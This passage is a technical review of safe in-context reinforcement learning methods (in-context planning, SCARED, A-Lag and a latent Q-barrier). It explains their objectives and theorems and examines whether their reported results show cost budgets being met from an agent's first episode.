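Filters, targets and optimal labels change which actions a model imitates. Engineers can also train a model on the returns and costs of its own actions, or add a step that compares possible actions before the agent takes one. Both approaches can make the first episode safer, but only if training included some information about the hazards. The most promising results come from SCARED, which optimises return and cost directly instead of imitating a source. A-Lag, a correction for distilled models, only starts working after the first episode.

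### Predicting outcomes before acting

Son and colleagues attribute the slow improvement of distilled models to the small updates their source learners make, and they add planning to the model. In training, the transformer learns to predict each recorded action and the reward and next state that followed it. At deployment, it proposes several actions and predicts what would follow each, and the agent takes the action that begins the most promising sequence. The weights stay fixed, but the predictions improve as the context fills.

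Planning can correct a habit that the model has copied from a slow learner. Suppose a distilled model has already hit an obstacle but still steps onto it 20 per cent of the time, because its source needed many updates to stop. If a planner draws five actions from the model and rejects that step whenever it has an alternative, it hits the obstacle only when all five draws are the bad step, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time.

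That example assumes that the planner counts the obstacle as a loss. The published method ranks actions by predicted reward alone, so it can turn an occasional unsafe action into the usual one. If crossing the obstacle earns slightly more than walking around it, the planner crosses whenever that action is among the five draws, which happens 67 per cent of the time.

Son and colleagues tested the method on dark rooms and simulated robot arms. They report that planning improved the models' performance and required far fewer interactions than earlier methods. They measured return and success but not cost, so the gains don't show whether planning makes an agent safer. Planning also leaves the model partly dependent on its source. When Chen and colleagues filtered the training histories, the planning method's return on robot-arm tasks rose by 46 per cent, so planning alone had not corrected everything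 the model learned from the histories.

In the first episode, the context is empty, so the predicted outcomes are averages over the training tasks. From its first move, a planner could avoid a pit that is in the same corner of every room, as long as falling in reduces the reward. But it can't predict where an obstacle will be if the position changes from room to room.

### Charging only for the cost above the budget

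Moeini and colleagues' method, SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), trains a model by trial and error on many tasks and penalises every episode that exceeds its cost budget. The model still reads a context of past episodes and keeps its weights fixed at deployment. It also receives the remaining budget as an input but no return target, so a user can't ask for an impossible combination of return and cost.

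The training objective is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau_k)]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)]-\delta\big)\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of episodes on one task, $\delta$ is the budget and $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of cost above it. After each change to the policy, the price changes according to the worst episode:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,\max_k\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)]-\delta\right)\right).$$

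Unlike a limit on average cost, this objective protects the first episode. The earlier agent that went 9 units over budget in its first episode and saved 9 units in later ones would receive no penalty under an ordinary penalty on the total. SCARED ignores the savings and penalises the first episode by $9\lambda$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ also rises by $9\eta$, because the worst episode was 9 over budget.

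Giving each episode its own penalty weight would have required Moeini and colleagues to fix the number of episodes in advance. The weights for later episodes would also have changed less often in short training runs. In their experiments, separate weights made training less stable and harder to tune.

Penalising only the obstacles over the budget also avoids the problem with a fixed penalty per obstacle, which can be too weak to enforce a limit or so strong that the agent never moves. Suppose reaching the goal scores 1, the budget is two obstacles, and one route crosses three obstacles while another crosses two. With a penalty of $\lambda = 2$ for each obstacle over the budget, the three-obstacle route scores −1 and the two-obstacle route still scores 1. Any $\lambda$ above zero gives the same ranking. If the three-obstacle route were the only one, any $\lambda$ above 1 would make the agent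 stay where it is.

### What the theorem proves

Moeini and colleagues prove that the fixed points of these updates solve the original constrained problem. A fixed point is a policy and a penalty weight that the updates leave unchanged. The weight would rise if any episode's expected cost exceeded the budget, so at a fixed point every episode, including the first, stays within the budget. The fixed-point policy also has the highest penalised score of all policies. Compliant policies incur no penalty, so their scores equal their returns, and no other compliant policy can earn a higher return.

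They also prove the reverse, that every optimal policy belongs to some fixed point. The penalty per unit of cost at that fixed point must be high enough that a policy gains nothing by exceeding the budget. They assume that expected return and cost are bounded and change continuously with the policy, that an optimal policy within the budget exists, and that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as its penalised version.

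The theorem describes where training could settle, but Moeini and colleagues leave open whether training gets there. The theorem also concerns exact expected costs, whereas the program uses recorded episodes. The program flags each episode that went over budget and penalises its actions by their predicted future cost. If the agent acts just as recklessly but happens to miss every obstacle, the program applies no penalty.

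Even an exact solution would guarantee compliance only on average over the training tasks. In the grid and navigation tasks, most training hazards are near the centre and most test hazards are near the edge, so a model that had learned to be careful near the centre might be less careful near the edge.

### Results against Safe AD

In all five environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the test episodes, and it outperformed Safe AD. A test with 100 different budgets is more useful for judging the early episodes. Moeini and colleagues plotted the cost of the highest-cost episode in each deployment, which would show a high-cost start that an average over episodes could hide. This maximum followed the budget closely, and they report that nearly all episodes stayed within it.

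The plotted maximum is still an average over test tasks, so a room where the agent exceeded the cost limit can be offset by one where it didn't. The paper doesn't report a violation rate for the first episode. Still, the maximum is much better evidence of a safe start than a low mean cost.

The comparison with Safe AD doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because context length and network size also differed. In the grid, SCARED's context held 1,500 steps, enough for all 50 episodes of up to 30 moves. Safe AD's held 100 steps, or just over three full-length episodes, so an early collision soon dropped out of it. Yet a longer context made Safe AD worse in a separate test, while a shorter one made SCARED worse. Safe AD had the larger network, with 25 million weights compared with SCARED's 6 million, so SCARED's advantage didn't come from size.

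Optimising outcomes wasn't enough by itself, either. Moeini and colleagues tested two methods that optimise return and cost but adapt to each new task by changing their weights. One, a version of MAML with a cost penalty, failed to become both safe and capable. The other, SafeMeta, earned high returns in the velocity tasks but didn't reduce its violations. Moeini and colleagues suggest that both methods fell short because they couldn't look up past episodes when choosing an action.

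SCARED can also be too cautious. In the later study of the latent Q-barrier, Kwon and colleagues tested it in the grid with a budget near 1, and its total return over the deployment stayed below 10. The same kind of model with their added check had a return above 40. Some slowness is unavoidable because such a budget allows only about three new squares per episode, so searching the whole nine-by-nine room takes about 25 episodes. But the result with the check suggests that SCARED was slower than it had to be.

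### The harm moves into training

SCARED starts training with random behaviour and a safety penalty of zero, so its first training episodes have no protection. The penalty rises only after the agent exceeds its budget. In a room with evenly scattered obstacles, a random agent hits one on more than a fifth of its turns. If the first 10,000 training steps were random, they would include about 2,000 hits.

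In a simulator, these hits do no damage, and they happen in one training run instead of in every deployment. But this approach requires training tasks where an agent can fail safely, whereas distillation can use existing histories, for example from machines whose failures happened years ago.

Distillation doesn't avoid harm in training if the source learner has to generate the histories first. For the grid, Moeini and colleagues used about 4 million steps for Safe AD, including its source learner's runs, and about 1 million for SCARED. SCARED may therefore have caused less harm in training as well as in deployment, but we can't tell from the number of steps alone, and they don't report how much harm either method caused during those steps.

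SCARED can learn kinds of caution that imitation leaves out. Falling into a pit that every room shares lowers the training score, so the model can learn to avoid it from the first move. It can also learn to slow down when its budget is small. Because the objective adds up returns over all episodes, it rewards accepting lower returns early to improve later episodes. A model trained this way could learn that scanning for the hazardous corridor raises its total return, which a decision-pretrained transformer never learns.

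### A penalty that starts after the first episode

A-Lag, short for action-level Lagrangian, keeps the distilled model and changes how the agent chooses from its probabilities. Kwon and colleagues add a small output to Safe AD that predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action. They train it on the recorded costs without letting it alter the rest of the network. At deployment, the agent chooses actions with probability

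$$\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\pi_\theta(a)\,\exp\left(-\lambda\,\hat c(a)\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the distilled policy. After each episode, the penalty changes with the difference between that episode's cost and the budget $B_0$:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\left(\lambda_{\max},\;\max\left(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k)-B_0}{B_{\max}}\right)\right).$$

$B_{\max}$ is the largest budget for the environment. The experimenters choose $\lambda_{\max}$ on training tasks and set the step size $\eta$ to the same value.

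In the grid, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1 and $B_{\max}$ is 15. Suppose the budget is 5 and the first episode costs 11. The penalty then rises from 0 to 0.4. The model measures predicted cost in standard deviations, so if the standard deviation is 0.3, stepping onto a known obstacle has a predicted cost of about 3.3. A distilled model that would take this step 20 per cent of the time without the penalty now takes it about 6 per cent of the time. If the second episode costs only 2, the penalty falls to 0.2 and the probability of taking the step rises again.

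A-Lag can't make the first episode of a deployment safer, because the penalty $\lambda$ starts at zero each time and doesn't change until the episode ends. Until then, the agent follows the distilled policy exactly. The correction can take several more episodes to build up. In runs on the training tasks, the average penalty peaked within the first three episodes in the navigation and velocity tasks, but not until around the tenth in the grid.

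Starting with a positive penalty would allow an earlier correction, but it might not help much. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed context,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c(a)]=-\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat c(a)),$$

so raising the penalty never raises the average predicted cost of the next action. If all actions have the same predicted cost, the variance is zero and the penalty changes nothing. In a new dark room, every unexplored neighbouring square may look equally risky. A penalty could then make the agent wait more often, since waiting on a clear square costs nothing, but it couldn't guide the agent around an obstacle that it hasn't found.

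The result also covers only predicted cost one step ahead, and a step that looks safe can lead into a part of the room where every exit is dangerous. The predictions depend on the teacher's data, too. The grid teacher avoids repeating costly moves, so its histories contain few examples of what happens when an agent repeats them.

### What the penalty changed

Each column of the table lists results for Safe AD, A-Lag with $\lambda$ fixed at zero, and the full A-Lag, in that order. The two A-Lag versions use the same trained weights, so only the penalty differs. Safe AD comes from separate training runs. All figures are averages over three training runs.

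| Environment | Final return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894, 0.877, 0.832 | 3.85, 3.64, 3.45 | 22.9%, 20.9%, 18.0% | 0.60, 0.54, 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 0.173, 0.156, 0.164 | 10.04, 10.20, 9.69 | 13.9%, 13.9%, 13.7% | 4.20, 4.24, 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 0.489, 0.506, 0.461 | 14.77, 14.28, 11.80 | 20.7%, 20.1%, 16.4% | 5.84, 5.72, 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7, 220.9, 218.5 | 3.70, 3.89, 3.59 | 12.3%, 18.2%, 15.8% | 2.46, 2.20, 1.99 |
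| Ant | 350.9, 289.0, 286.4 | 5.55, 3.54, 4.08 | 35.6%, 21.0%, 18.4% | 2.17, 1.56, 2.23 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but its final return was lower in four of them. It did not combine a lower violation rate with a higher return in any environment. In HalfCheetah, it exceeded the budget more often than Safe AD, though by less each time.

The comparison with $\lambda=0$ is better evidence of the penalty's effect. The violation rate fell in every environment, though only barely in PointGoal. CarGoal had one of the clearest improvements. Its excess cost fell by 30 per cent, though its return also fell by 9 per cent.

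In Ant, the penalty lowered the violation rate from 21.0 to 18.4 per cent but raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. The agent exceeded its budget less often, but the average overrun grew from about 7 to 12. Most of the change in mean cost came from one training run, where it rose by 1.45. In the other two runs, it changed by −0.06 and +0.22.

Comparing A-Lag only with Safe AD would also be misleading on Ant. A-Lag's mean cost there was 1.47 lower than Safe AD's, but it was even lower with the penalty switched off. Both models use the same loss for choosing actions, so A-Lag's advantage may come from chance differences in training.

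The benefit also depends on the histories. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of strong-expert histories, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in 16 of 25 combinations of environment and data. In Ant with no strong-expert histories, A-Lag's mean cost was 18.95, compared with 6.15 for Safe AD.

They also tested penalties that stay constant throughout a deployment and can therefore act in the first episode. In the grid, a constant penalty of 0.3 gave a violation rate of 19.0 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent without a penalty and 18.0 per cent with the changing one. These rates cover all 50 episodes, so they don't show whether the constant penalty reduced violations at the start. In the navigation tasks, violations sometimes became more frequent as the constant penalty rose.

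### Checking future cost against the remaining budget

The latent Q-barrier compares the budget the agent has left with the cost that each action is likely to lead to over the rest of the episode. Kwon and colleagues train four networks, called critics, to predict this future cost from a compact summary of the context and the current state. The check uses the highest of the four predictions, $\hat Q(a)$, to reduce the risk of underestimating danger. When the agent can choose from a short list of actions, as in the grid, it chooses with probability

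$$\pi_{\text{check}}(a)\propto\pi(a)\,\exp\left(-\max\left(0,\;\hat Q(a)-B\right)\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy and $B$ is the remaining budget. An action that fits within the budget carries no penalty. Suppose 3 units of budget remain, and the policy gives 60 per cent to an action with a predicted cost of 5 and 40 per cent to one with a predicted cost of 2. The check lowers the probability of the expensive action to about 17 per cent. If every action would exceed the budget by the same amount, the penalties cancel out and the check has no effect.

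For a robot with continuous controls, the program draws eight possible actions from the original policy and chooses among them. It can't choose a safe action that isn't among the eight. If each draw has a 90 per cent chance of being dangerous, all eight are dangerous 43 per cent of the time.

Unlike A-Lag, the check can act on the first step, before any collision, but only when the predicted cost is high compared with the whole budget. The version used in the experiments is more permissive than the formula because it first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 in the grid and velocity tasks and by 1.5 in navigation. A robot with 20 units left in a navigation task therefore faces no penalty until an action's predicted cost exceeds 30.

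Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly the safety margin can shrink. The margin of an action is the remaining budget minus its predicted future cost. After the agent takes an action with margin $b_t$, the best margin available at the next step satisfies

$$b_{t+1}\ge b_t-\Delta_t-L\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is how far the critic underestimated the next cost plus its own later prediction. The error in predicting the next state is at most $\varepsilon$, and $L$ limits how sharply the critic's prediction changes with the state. With a margin of 1 and errors of 0.2 and 0.1, some action at the next step has a margin of at least 0.7.

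If the initial margin is at least zero, the episode's cost can exceed the budget by at most the sum of the errors over the episode, plus a term for each time the agent takes an action that doesn't have the lowest predicted cost. Total errors of 0.1 per step would allow an overrun of 3 in an episode of 30 moves. The bound depends on the size of the errors, which it doesn't limit, and it applies to the unscaled budget, not the more permissive one used in the experiments. In a related test, the critics' predictions were high enough on only about 70 to 90 per cent of steps, depending on the environment.

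### A lower cost, but not always at the start

Kwon and colleagues compared SCARED with and without the check. In each column of the table, the figure for SCARED alone comes first. For the two navigation tasks, the mean costs exclude the episodes before the checked agent's cost fell below that of SCARED alone.

| Environment | Mean return | Mean cost | First episode with a lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
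| DarkRoom | 0.62, 0.90 | 1.66, 0.87 | 1 |
| PointGoal | – | 4.00, 2.99 | 3 |
| CarGoal | – | 2.95, 2.37 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8, 154.3 | 1.84, 0.35 | 1 |
| Ant | 247.8, 324.4 | 1.34, 0.34 | 1 |

The results in DarkRoom and Ant are encouraging, because return was higher and cost lower from the start. In HalfCheetah, the lower cost came with a 39 per cent lower return. Errors in predicting the next state were largest there, which Kwon and colleagues suggest made the check too cautious.

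In PointGoal and CarGoal, the higher early cost came with a higher return. That cost may still have been within the budget, which ranged from 10 to 50, so the check would often not have been needed. But if an agent needs to be safest in its first episode, a check that lowers cost only from the second or third episode helps little.

The model with the check was also trained with additional losses that shape its internal summary of the context, so it might have behaved differently even with the check switched off. That could explain why its cost was higher at the start even though the check only discourages costly actions.

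Making the check stricter didn't clearly improve it. A version that removes every action predicted to exceed the budget, whenever an alternative exists, performed about the same in most environments but raised both return and cost in HalfCheetah. Increasing the number of proposed actions from 4 to as many as 32 made little difference in navigation but tended to raise both return and cost in the velocity tasks.

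These experiments don't show that the check can repair a distilled model, because SCARED had already trained on cost. A distilled model may propose riskier actions, and the critics would have to learn the future costs of its behaviour. Kwon and colleagues say in their work on A-Lag that they haven't tested a learned check of this kind on the distilled model.

### When each method can first act

| Method | First chance to change an action | What it needs from training |
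|---|---|---|
| In-context planning | First step | Predictions of reward and the next state; the published version doesn't predict cost |
| SCARED | First step | Experience of costs on similar tasks |
| A-Lag | Second episode, if the first exceeded the budget | Predictions of the next step's cost |
| Latent Q-barrier | First step, if predicted cost exceeds the scaled budget | Predictions of cost over the rest of the episode |

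The difference matters most for hazards that all tasks share. If every room had a pit in the same corner, SCARED and the Q-barrier could both learn in training to avoid it in the first episode. An agent with A-Lag would fall in as often as the distilled model does, even if the network predicted the cost correctly. If each fall costs 1 and the budget is 2, one fall per episode never raises the penalty, so A-Lag leaves the behaviour unchanged throughout deployment. A-Lag is meant only to keep the agent within its budget.

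None of the methods can locate a hazard that neither training nor the context reveals. In the corridor with an obstacle hidden on the left or right, a robot that has to walk through would still hit it half the time on its first trip. If the robot is allowed to wait, a successfully trained SCARED model with a budget of zero would stay at the entrance and earn nothing.
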